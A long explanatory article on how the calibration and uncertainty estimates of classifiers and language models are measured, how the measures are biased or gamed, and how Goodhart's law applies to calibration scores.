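The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, because fewer samples give a gap with the wrong sign. In an example from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, a true gap of 0.010 is measured as 0.025 on average, and a true gap of 0.045 as 0.047. The bias is therefore largest for the best-calibrated models. It is also larger for small groups of people. If a hospital tests a model separately on a large and a small ethnic group, the model can look less well calibrated for the small group simply because that group has fewer patients.

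Because of this bias, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 1% on the test Guo and colleagues used, which had 10,000 images and 15 bins. Temperature scaling clearly reduced the error when it lowered the measured ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, but the test could hardly show how far the remaining true error was from zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS calibration error of about 3% with ten equally filled bins. Chance cannot explain the difference between two models at 20% and 51%, but it could easily explain a difference of one percentage point.

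*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects the ECE of a badly calibrated language model. It drew random subsets from 771 test sentences and computed the ECE of each. The average ECE fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, as expected when the true error is large. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, partly because subsets of 500 out of 771 share most of their sentences.

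A language model's confidence can itself be an estimate, which adds another source of error. If a tester samples ten answers and seven agree, the confidence of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) bounds the resulting error in ECE using the average error in the confidence and the chance that sampling picks a different answer from the one the model gives most often. For the paper's basic estimator, both quantities shrink towards zero as the number of samples per question grows, but adding more questions does not remove them.

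Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two kinds of correction. The plug-in method calculates the bias that would arise if the measured gap were the true one, and subtracts it. This removes too little when the true gap is near zero, because the measured gap is usually larger than the true one, and larger gaps produce less bias. The inversion method finds the true gap that would produce the measured gap on average. In the 20-answer bin, a measured gap of 0.10 becomes about 0.083, and any measured gap below 0.071 becomes zero. In their tests, applying a single inversion factor to the whole calibration curve removed the most bias, although it could make the estimate slightly less accurate when there was little bias.

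### When the choice of measure changes the winner

Researchers use calibration error to choose between recalibration methods, which adjust a trained model's confidences. By 2019 they usually used ECE for this. Nixon and colleagues tested whether changing the measure would change the choice. They built 32 versions of calibration error from five two-way options: equal-width or equal-mass bins, the top answer or all classes, pooled or per-class results, a threshold or none, and absolute or squared gaps. They then used each version to rank eight recalibration methods on a single image classifier.

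Six of the eight methods came first under at least one version, including temperature scaling under ordinary ECE. Isotonic regression, which adjusts confidences using a rising step function fitted to held-out results, came first under some versions and last under others. The rankings also changed with the number of bins. Across settings from 10 to 50 bins, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings.

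They also found that a calibration method can look better than it is when the measure shares its assumptions. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data, so it directly targets the gap between confidence and accuracy that ECE measures. On ImageNet it reduced ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed ECE separately for each class, the reduction was only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. A version of histogram binning that treated each class separately lowered the per-class error further, to 0.156, but raised ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.083.

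When measures disagree, we cannot tell which is closest to the truth, because the true calibration error of a real network is unknown. Roelofs and colleagues therefore used simulated data. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and generated artificial test results from those curves. Since they knew the curves, they could calculate the true error and compare each estimate with it.

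Equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators tested. A new estimator proposed in the same paper uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Each estimator was also used to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The standard ECE led to the same choice as the paper's best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers, and the new estimator did so for seven.

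This was evidence against the standard ECE, but the comparison somewhat favoured the new estimator, because every curve in the simulation fit its assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. An older estimator, which calculates the bias in each bin and subtracts it, did better for perfectly calibrated models.

In the simulations, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Roelofs and colleagues also warn that some training methods penalise calibration error on batches of about 128 examples, where much of the penalty may come from bias in the estimate.

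### Doing without bins

Lane counts about ten new calibration measures a year since 2017. His review describes 82 measures and sorts those for classifiers into four families. Point-based measures, such as the Brier score, score each prediction separately. Bin-based measures include ECE and its variants. Kernel and curve-based measures fit a smooth calibration curve. Cumulative measures sort the predictions by confidence and track the running difference between confidence and accuracy. A fifth family covers object detectors, which must locate objects as well as identify them.

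A kernel estimator replaces each bin with a weighted average in which answers with similar confidences count most. A small change in one prediction then has a small effect, whereas with bins it can move an answer into a different bin. The tester still has to choose the width of the average. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for realistic ones.

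V-ECE, from Berta and colleagues, avoids both bins and smoothing widths. It fits a recalibration method to part of the data, applies it to the rest, and uses only the direction of each correction. Each prediction's score is the outcome minus the prediction if the method would raise it, and the prediction minus the outcome if the method would lower it. The estimate is the average score. For answers at 0.95 confidence that are right 80% of the time, lowering the confidence gives an average score of +0.15, while raising it gives −0.15.

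A wrong direction can only reduce the average, so V-ECE never exceeds the true error in expectation. It therefore tends to underestimate the error, whereas ordinary ECE tends to overestimate it on a small test set. On a benchmark made from real classifiers with known calibration errors, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

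### Why ECE can jump

The faults described so far are in the estimates of ECE, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, point out a fault in ECE itself that would remain even with unlimited data and no bins.

A very small change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in its ECE. Suppose half of a set of questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", and a model gives every question a 0.5 probability of "yes". The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If each prediction then moves by 0.001, to 0.501 where the answer is "yes" and to 0.499 where it is "no", the frequency of "yes" is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. The gap between predicted probability and frequency is 0.499 in both groups, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.499.

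Binning does not solve this problem, because the result depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two predictions and gives an error of about one half, while an odd number puts both in the same bin and gives zero. Real networks are prone to the problem because their output probabilities are nearly continuous, so almost every prediction has its own value.

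Błasiok and colleagues instead propose distance from calibration, the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving every prediction back to 0.5 is enough. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that if the predictions move by an average of ε, the distance changes by at most ε.

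The exact distance is hard to obtain. It depends on which inputs received which predictions, and testers normally keep only the predictions and outcomes. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected for the general case. The number of samples needed to estimate it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which rules out direct estimation for photographs or text.

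Testers can use approximations instead. One is the Laplace-kernel calibration error,

√[(1/n²) × Σ (y_i − v_i)(y_j − v_j) e^(−|v_i − v_j|)],

where v is a prediction, y is the outcome as 1 or 0, and the sum runs over every pair of predictions i and j. Each term multiplies two errors, and the exponential gives more weight to pairs with similar predictions. If nearby predictions are all too high, or all too low, the products are positive and the total is large. If their errors are unrelated, the products tend to cancel.

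Błasiok and colleagues prove that this measure is small when the distance from calibration is small and large when the distance is large. They also prove that the Gaussian kernel, another common choice, does not have this property. The measure approximates the distance only loosely, as must any measure computed only from predictions and outcomes. The paper constructs two cases with the same pattern of predictions and outcomes, so every such measure gives them the same score. The distance can nevertheless be around 0.01 in one and around 0.1 in the other, ignoring constant factors.

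One recommendation for people who still want to use bins is to shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the bin width to the binned ECE. The sum is then an upper bound on the distance from calibration, apart from sampling error. With ten bins, the added width is 0.1, so if the binned ECE were 0.03, we would know only that the distance is at most 0.13.

### Testable and useful for decisions

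The jump in ECE carries information, even though it looks like a defect. In the last example, somebody who noticed what 0.501 and 0.499 meant could predict every answer. Whether a measure should register this depends on what users will do with the predictions.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a calibration measure. A measure is testable if one can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, whatever the data are like. It is actionable if a low value guarantees that acting on the model's probabilities will work nearly as well as the best rule based on them. The paper proves that ECE is actionable but not testable in general, and that distance from calibration is testable but not actionable.

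Their example of the opposite problem fits the earlier decision rule, in which a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses 3, and the user acts above a confidence of 0.75. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 answers right, and gives 0.74 confidence to the right answers and 0.76 to the wrong ones. Moving every confidence by 0.01, to 0.75, would calibrate the model perfectly, so its distance from calibration is 0.01. But the user acts on only the 25 wrong answers and loses 75 points. Binned ECE is also small. With ten bins, all the answers fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where the average confidence is 0.745 and the accuracy is 0.75, so the binned ECE is 0.005. The true ECE, which compares each exact confidence with its accuracy, is 0.385.

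The true ECE limits how much a user can lose by trusting the model's probabilities. But estimating it requires many answers with exactly the same confidence, which a continuous confidence scale does not provide. Rossellini and colleagues show that any procedure that guarantees a low ECE for every possible data set must return a model that nearly always uses a limited number of confidence values. Methods such as temperature scaling, which leave the scale continuous, therefore cannot offer that guarantee.

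They propose Cutoff Calibration Error as a compromise. Its formula is

max over intervals I of |average of (y − v), counting only predictions v in I|,

where predictions outside the interval count as zero. In the example above, the interval from 0.75 to 1 contains a quarter of the answers, all wrong at 0.76 confidence, and contributes 0.19. The interval below 0.75 contributes slightly more, 0.195, which is the final score. The measure therefore detects the failure that distance from calibration misses.

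Its guarantee for decisions is slightly weaker than that of ECE, because it compares the user's results only with rules that make action more likely as confidence rises. Most users would accept this restriction, since few would act at a confidence of 0.74 but not at 0.76. Its guarantee of testability is less helpful in practice, because the proved bound on the sampling error is large. The bound is about 22/√n for n examples at 95% certainty, which is 0.22 for 10,000 examples. The actual error may be much smaller, but using this bound to prove that it is below 0.05 would take about 200,000 examples.

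### Counting confident errors

ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that this understates the danger near certainty. If a model is right 50% of the time when its confidence is 0.55, it makes 50 errors per 100 answers where a user would expect 45. If it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.95, it makes 10 errors per 100 answers, twice the 5 a user would expect.

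Their Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) gives each wrong answer a weight that grows as its confidence approaches 1:

CSR = (1/N) × Σ over wrong answers of 1 / (1 − confidence).

If a model is calibrated, a share 1 − c of its answers at confidence c are wrong. Each wrong answer contributes 1/(1 − c), so the CSR is 1. If we assign every answer in the three-bin table its bin's average confidence, the CSR is (8/0.45 + 9/0.25 + 10/0.05)/100 = 2.54. A calibrated model would need about two and a half times as many answers to produce these errors. The ten errors in the highest-confidence bin account for nearly four-fifths of the total.

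One confident error can make CSR very large while barely changing ECE. On a 1,000-question test, a wrong answer given with 0.999999 confidence adds 1,000 to the CSR and at most 0.001 to the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that CSR can be arbitrarily high however low the ECE is.

They tested the measure on fifteen data sets, using XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rather than neural networks. They compared the raw confidences with confidences adjusted by isotonic regression and by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. The table shows how many data sets had a CSR more than one standard deviation above 1, and how many had a CSR more than three above.

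| Confidences | More than one standard deviation | More than three |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The paper calls a model risky if its score exceeds the lower threshold. In theory, a perfectly calibrated model would exceed it by chance about 16% of the time, or on two or three data sets out of fifteen. The three cases above the threshold after Platt scaling are therefore not evidence of overconfidence, but the ten large excesses after isotonic regression are. The paper also converts the number of standard deviations into a "risk probability". A value of 84% means that a calibrated model would usually score lower, not that the model has an 84% chance of being overconfident.

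These results seem to conflict with those of Rossellini and colleagues, who prove that isotonic regression controls Cutoff Calibration Error and that Platt scaling may fail to calibrate a model even with unlimited data. The results differ because a rare error can affect CSR far more than Cutoff Calibration Error. If every held-out answer in the top group was right, isotonic regression gives that group a confidence of exactly 1. A later error there adds only 1/N to Cutoff Calibration Error but makes CSR infinite unless the tester caps the confidences just below 1.

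CSR is the more relevant measure when a wrong answer does thousands of times as much harm as a right one does good, because users would then act only on answers the model is almost certain of. But CSR is so sensitive to confident errors that a single mislabelled test question can ruin a good model's score. Lane raises the same objection to the logarithmic loss, which also penalises confident errors without limit.

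### What a calibration report should state

A report of calibration error should include enough detail for a reader to recompute the figure. It should state the kind of confidence, the number of test cases, the number and type of bins, whether the gaps are absolute or squared, and whether the figure covers every class or only the top answer. For a language model, it should also give the prompt and, if the confidence comes from repeated sampling, the number of samples per question. If the developers recalibrated the model, they should confirm that they used data separate from the test cases.

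The measured ECE also needs a baseline, because a value of 0.03 could be a serious error on a million cases but due to chance on 500. One way to find the baseline is to keep the model's confidences and draw artificial outcomes at random, so that an answer with confidence 0.8 is right with probability 0.8. The average ECE over many such draws is what a perfectly calibrated model would get on average on that test. To estimate the uncertainty in the measured value, Lane describes bootstrapping, which recomputes the metric on many data sets drawn with replacement from the original. A report that compares groups of people should give the baseline and uncertainty for each group, or compare samples of equal size.

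A reliability diagram that includes the number of answers in each bin shows which confidence levels are miscalibrated, and separate totals for overconfidence and underconfidence show the direction of the errors. The report should also give accuracy and discrimination, because a model can have an ECE of zero and still perform poorly on both.

If users will act on answers whose confidence exceeds a known threshold, the most useful figure may be the accuracy of those answers. In the three-bin example, 40 of the 50 answers with confidence above 0.9 were right. Their accuracy was therefore 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, while their average confidence was 95%.

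## How are uncertainty estimates produced and tested?

A network's softmax probability requires no extra computation, but it is often overconfident. Engineers can correct it after training or replace it with another signal, such as how much several networks or several answers disagree. Most of these signals require more computation, and each misses certain errors. Engineers cannot choose among them using calibration error alone.

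### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the repair that worked best for Guo and colleagues, computes confidence as

confidence = max over k of exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_k is the logit for class k and T is the temperature. Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the predicted class cannot change. As T grows, the probabilities move towards 1/K for K classes. As T shrinks towards zero, the top probability approaches 1.

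Engineers choose the temperature T by running the trained network on held-out data and finding the value that gives the lowest average negative log-probability of the correct class. Suppose a two-class network gives 0.95 confidence to every held-out answer and is right 80% of the time. The gap between its logits is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and a confidence of 0.80 needs a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, so T = 2.94/1.39 = 2.12. With this T, a later answer's raw confidence of 0.99 is lowered to 0.90.

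Guo and colleagues found the scale in a fraction of a second. More flexible corrections did no better. When they fitted a separate scale for each class, the scales were nearly identical. A full matrix of weights overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%.

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence using a single number, T, which contains no information about which answers are wrong. With two classes, it keeps all the confidences in the same order, so AUROC does not change. With more classes, the order can shift a little, but a confident error will usually remain among the most confident answers. Developers also need to refit T after further training, because training can change the model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning for correct answers raised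 the average confidence of the language model Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually with the same design but different random starting weights. Its forecast is the average of their probabilities. The entropy of a forecast, −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. To measure how much the networks disagree, subtract the average entropy of their individual forecasts from the entropy of the ensemble's forecast.

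In the earlier case, where half the networks gave 0.95 and half gave 0.05, the averaged forecast has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own forecast has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the networks.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training and five times the computation for each input. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training. Dropout switches off random units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input many times and treating the varying outputs as an ensemble. But these partial networks share most of their weights, so they are more likely than separately trained networks to make the same mistakes.

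*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rates both methods as high-cost for language models because they require full training and access to the weights. Both also miss false statements repeated in the training data, because every member learns them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a confidence. The usual version has four steps:

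1. Set aside cases with known answers that the network did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate α, say 0.1. Rank the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new case, output every class whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

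The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct class) ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which for 99 old cases and one new one means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. The network need not be calibrated or even accurate. But the argument fails if the new case comes from a different source, such as another hospital.

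The method needs no retraining and little computation beyond a sort. Testers check average set size and coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the correct answer. They need both measures because a procedure that ignored the input, listing every class 90% of the time and no classes otherwise, would still have 90% coverage. At the same coverage, smaller sets are more informative.

Coverage is an average over all cases, so a 90% guarantee allows 95% coverage on common cases that make up nine-tenths of the total and 45% on the rare remaining tenth. The skin classifier gave a patient an 80% probability of a harmless mole, 19% of an infection and 1% of cancer. With a cutoff of 15%, the prediction set includes mole and infection but not cancer. If cancer is rare, the procedure could omit cancer from the sets of nearly all patients who have it and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can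 set a separate cutoff for each class, but they need enough known cases of cancer to do this.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of classes. One can sample several answers from a language model and use them as the candidates, but if none of them is correct, no cutoff will give a set that contains a correct answer.

### Testing whether confidence finds the errors

A tester can compute AUROC by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, this is true of five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83.

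AUROC and ECE can rank two models in opposite orders. In the table, both models answer 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 right answers | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Confidence on the 20 wrong answers | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers | 4 on average | 20 |

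Model A has the better ECE and even the better Brier score, but Model B is far more useful to a reviewer. Replacing B's 0.6 with 1 and its 0.5 with 0 would also make its confidence perfect. The same kind of replacement can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

The same reversal appears in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. When the model reasoned and then stated its confidence once, the ECE was 0.010 and the AUROC 0.682. When it gave two candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the researchers averaged over five attempts, the ECE was 0.169 and the AUROC 0.823. The model got only 22 of 500 questions wrong with one method and 34 with the other,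 so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05.

This imprecision gets worse as models improve, because AUROC compares a model's errors with its correct answers, and better models make fewer errors. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC, 0.786 against 0.873. Those figures are based on 108 questions, of which GPT-4.1-mini got four wrong and GPT-4.1-nano got six wrong.

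### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate falls as a model abstains more often. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps the top 20%, then the top 40% and so on, and computes the risk each time. The table shows the results for 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

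| Answers kept | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Top 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Top 60 | 8 | 13.3% |
| Top 80 | 17 | 21.3% |
| All 100 | 30 | 30% |

A hospital that sends the fifth of its cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor would reduce the error rate on the remaining cases from 30% to 21.3%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 30% however many cases the hospital sent. If confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the top 70 answers out of 100 would contain no errors and the top 80 would contain ten, an error rate of 12.5%.

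The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It depends on accuracy as well as discrimination, so comparing it across tasks can mislead. Ou and colleagues found that one uncertainty measure on Qwen3-4B had an AURC of 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.34 on programming tasks. But its AUROC was 0.75 on trivia and only 0.47 on programming, which is no better than chance. The AURC was lower on programming only because the model got more of those tasks right.

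### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another test measures whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. The tester mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as road scenes and X-rays, and computes an AUROC for how well the uncertainty estimates separate them. Houben and colleagues list several remedies for overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, including adjusting the confidence afterwards, training the network to give low confidence on examples of such inputs, and using a second network that is trained to reconstruct familiar images and reconstructs others poorly. Most of this work is on classifying whole images, and far less is on locating objects within a scene.

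A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. It will also miss the network's ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Semantic entropy

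Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement within a single language model. They sampled ten answers to each question and used another model to group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. Semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.80 if they fall into groups of seven, two and one, and 2.30 if they all differ.

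Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method does not help with errors a model has learned and repeats consistently.

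Later work found many errors that models repeat when sampled again. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters had made with at least 0.95 confidence. They sampled each question ten more times, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept giving the same false answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones.

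Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found identical answers for about 12% of the errors that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made on a reading test. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that the samples fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

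Some of this variation comes from the methods. Huang and colleagues counted only high-confidence errors and sampled at a fairly low temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by an overall similarity score, which can put two sentences with different numbers in the same group. This is a particular risk with financial summaries, where the 99% came from. A finer measure of similarity had an AUROC of 0.750 on the same task with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the answers differed in informative ways. Instruction tuning can't fully explain the low scores either, because Farquhar and colleagues also used tuned models.

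Sampling takes a lot of compute. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with five samples takes 6 times as much compute as generating a single answer, and 11 times as much with ten.

### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, and estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trains a probe by collecting a model's answers to 1,000 questions, having another model mark them, and fitting the probe to 70% of the results. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely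 give to outsiders.

Probes do well on questions like those they were trained on. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.868 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations after the question but before the model had written anything. A probe trained on trivia predicted whether the model would answer other knowledge questions correctly, and did so better than the model's stated confidence.

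Probes transfer less reliably when the subject changes more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Before Answering* that the gains of probes trained on mathematics did not reliably carry over to code and factual questions.

A probe learns from answers marked right or wrong, so it could in principle catch a false belief that the model repeats every time, though it is unclear how often it would. Huang and colleagues traced the predicted word through the layers of Mistral-7B and found that confident errors and confident right answers settled in the same late layers, with no earlier sign to distinguish them. They did not train a probe, which might find a difference that this method misses. *Entropy Alone* also describes a small classifier that combines the probe's estimate with the semantic entropy, so that a unanimous answer can still count as risky.

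### Stated confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model that outputs text, even if the company providing it withholds token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned these probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

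How well a model's confidence predicts correctness depends heavily on when the model is asked. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.500 before it attempted them, the same as guessing, and 0.791 afterwards. Asking beforehand could prevent wasted attempts, but here it gave no useful guidance on which problems to skip.

Models also differ greatly in how reliable their stated confidence is. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and only Gemini's stated confidence was much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. Asking Gemini in a second step whether its answer was true reduced this to 0.507. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and finds that newer models are not always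 better calibrated. Any model will tend to state high confidence in a false belief that it holds firmly.

### Recent comparisons on language models

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's text output. The table shows averages over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each of three open-ended question sets. "Several candidates" means the model listed possible answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities adding up to 1. "Pairwise agreement" averages how well the sampled answers support one another, without sorting them into groups.

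| Method | Answers generated per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Several candidates | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Semantic entropy | 6 | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Pairwise agreement | 6 | 0.782 | 0.135 |
| Several candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 |

Having the model weigh alternatives once did about as well as semantic entropy and needed only a sixth as many generated answers. The ECE figures for semantic entropy and pairwise agreement are less comparable, because the researchers had to convert these methods' raw scores into probabilities. Methods that combined stated confidence with agreement between samples also did well. Debates between several copies of a model did worse, possibly because the majority's arguments led the minority to abandon correct answers.

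Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods and found that two measures of agreement between samples, including the pairwise one, ranked best overall. But the best method depended heavily on the task. With Qwen3-4B, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.48 on programming. Stated confidence varied less, with 0.73 on trivia and 0.66 on programming.

Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the most recent model in the three comparisons, on seven tasks. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62. A score built from token probabilities across the same sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 and beat semantic entropy on every task. Each task had only 30 to 200 examples, so the ranking of the leading methods is uncertain. The token score also missed some errors, since 21% to 56% of the wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group had lower token uncertainty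 than a typical right answer.

Such an error passes both checks because the model repeats it and gives it a high probability each time. Comparison with a different model can reveal it, since the second model may not make the same error. Wang and Zhang cite work in which even a weaker model added useful information, though two models trained on similar text may have learned the same mistake.

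## Why might a better calibration score not mean a safer model?

Users want a model's harmful errors to come with low enough confidence that somebody catches them. Developers can't fully measure this before release, so they compute ECE or a Brier score on test questions and use the result to choose, train and advertise models. The score is then a proxy for safety, and Goodhart's law suggests that it may stop tracking safety once people work to improve it. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when somebody uses it for control. His remark does not explain why a proxy fails or how soon, but later authors have classified the causes and worked out some of the mathematics.

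### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. The candidates with the best scores tend to be both good and lucky, so they turn out worse than their scores suggest. If a developer tests 50 versions of a model on 500 questions each and releases the one with the lowest ECE, its ECE will probably be higher on new questions, because the low score was partly luck.

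Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy pushes the system into a range where nobody has checked how the proxy relates to the goal. Among ordinary models, a lower ECE may go with more useful confidence estimates, but the model with the lowest ECE may give every answer the same confidence.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing from this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, models that can detect which of their answers are likely to be wrong may hedge more often, but training a model to add "I'm not sure" does not improve its ability to detect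 wrong answers.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends, as Brier feared forecasters would. For example, a company that knew a leaderboard's bin boundaries could improve its calibration score by adjusting its model's confidences so that overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out within each bin.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that as optimisation gets stronger, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Extremal and adversarial failures may give no sign under weak optimisation. A developer who has corrected ECE for sampling noise therefore can't assume that ECE is now safe to optimise.

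### Why extreme errors decide the outcome

The simplest mathematical model treats the proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ that is independent of it:

M = G + ξ.

One way to represent optimisation is to keep only the candidates whose M is above a threshold, then see how their average G changes as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, 2024) and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) both found that this change depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

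Suppose that the goal G and ξ both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Half of the proxy's variance comes from the goal, so a candidate with a proxy score of m has an expected goal of m/2. A score of 2 implies an expected goal of 1, and a score of 6 implies 3. Stricter selection therefore always raises the expected goal, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

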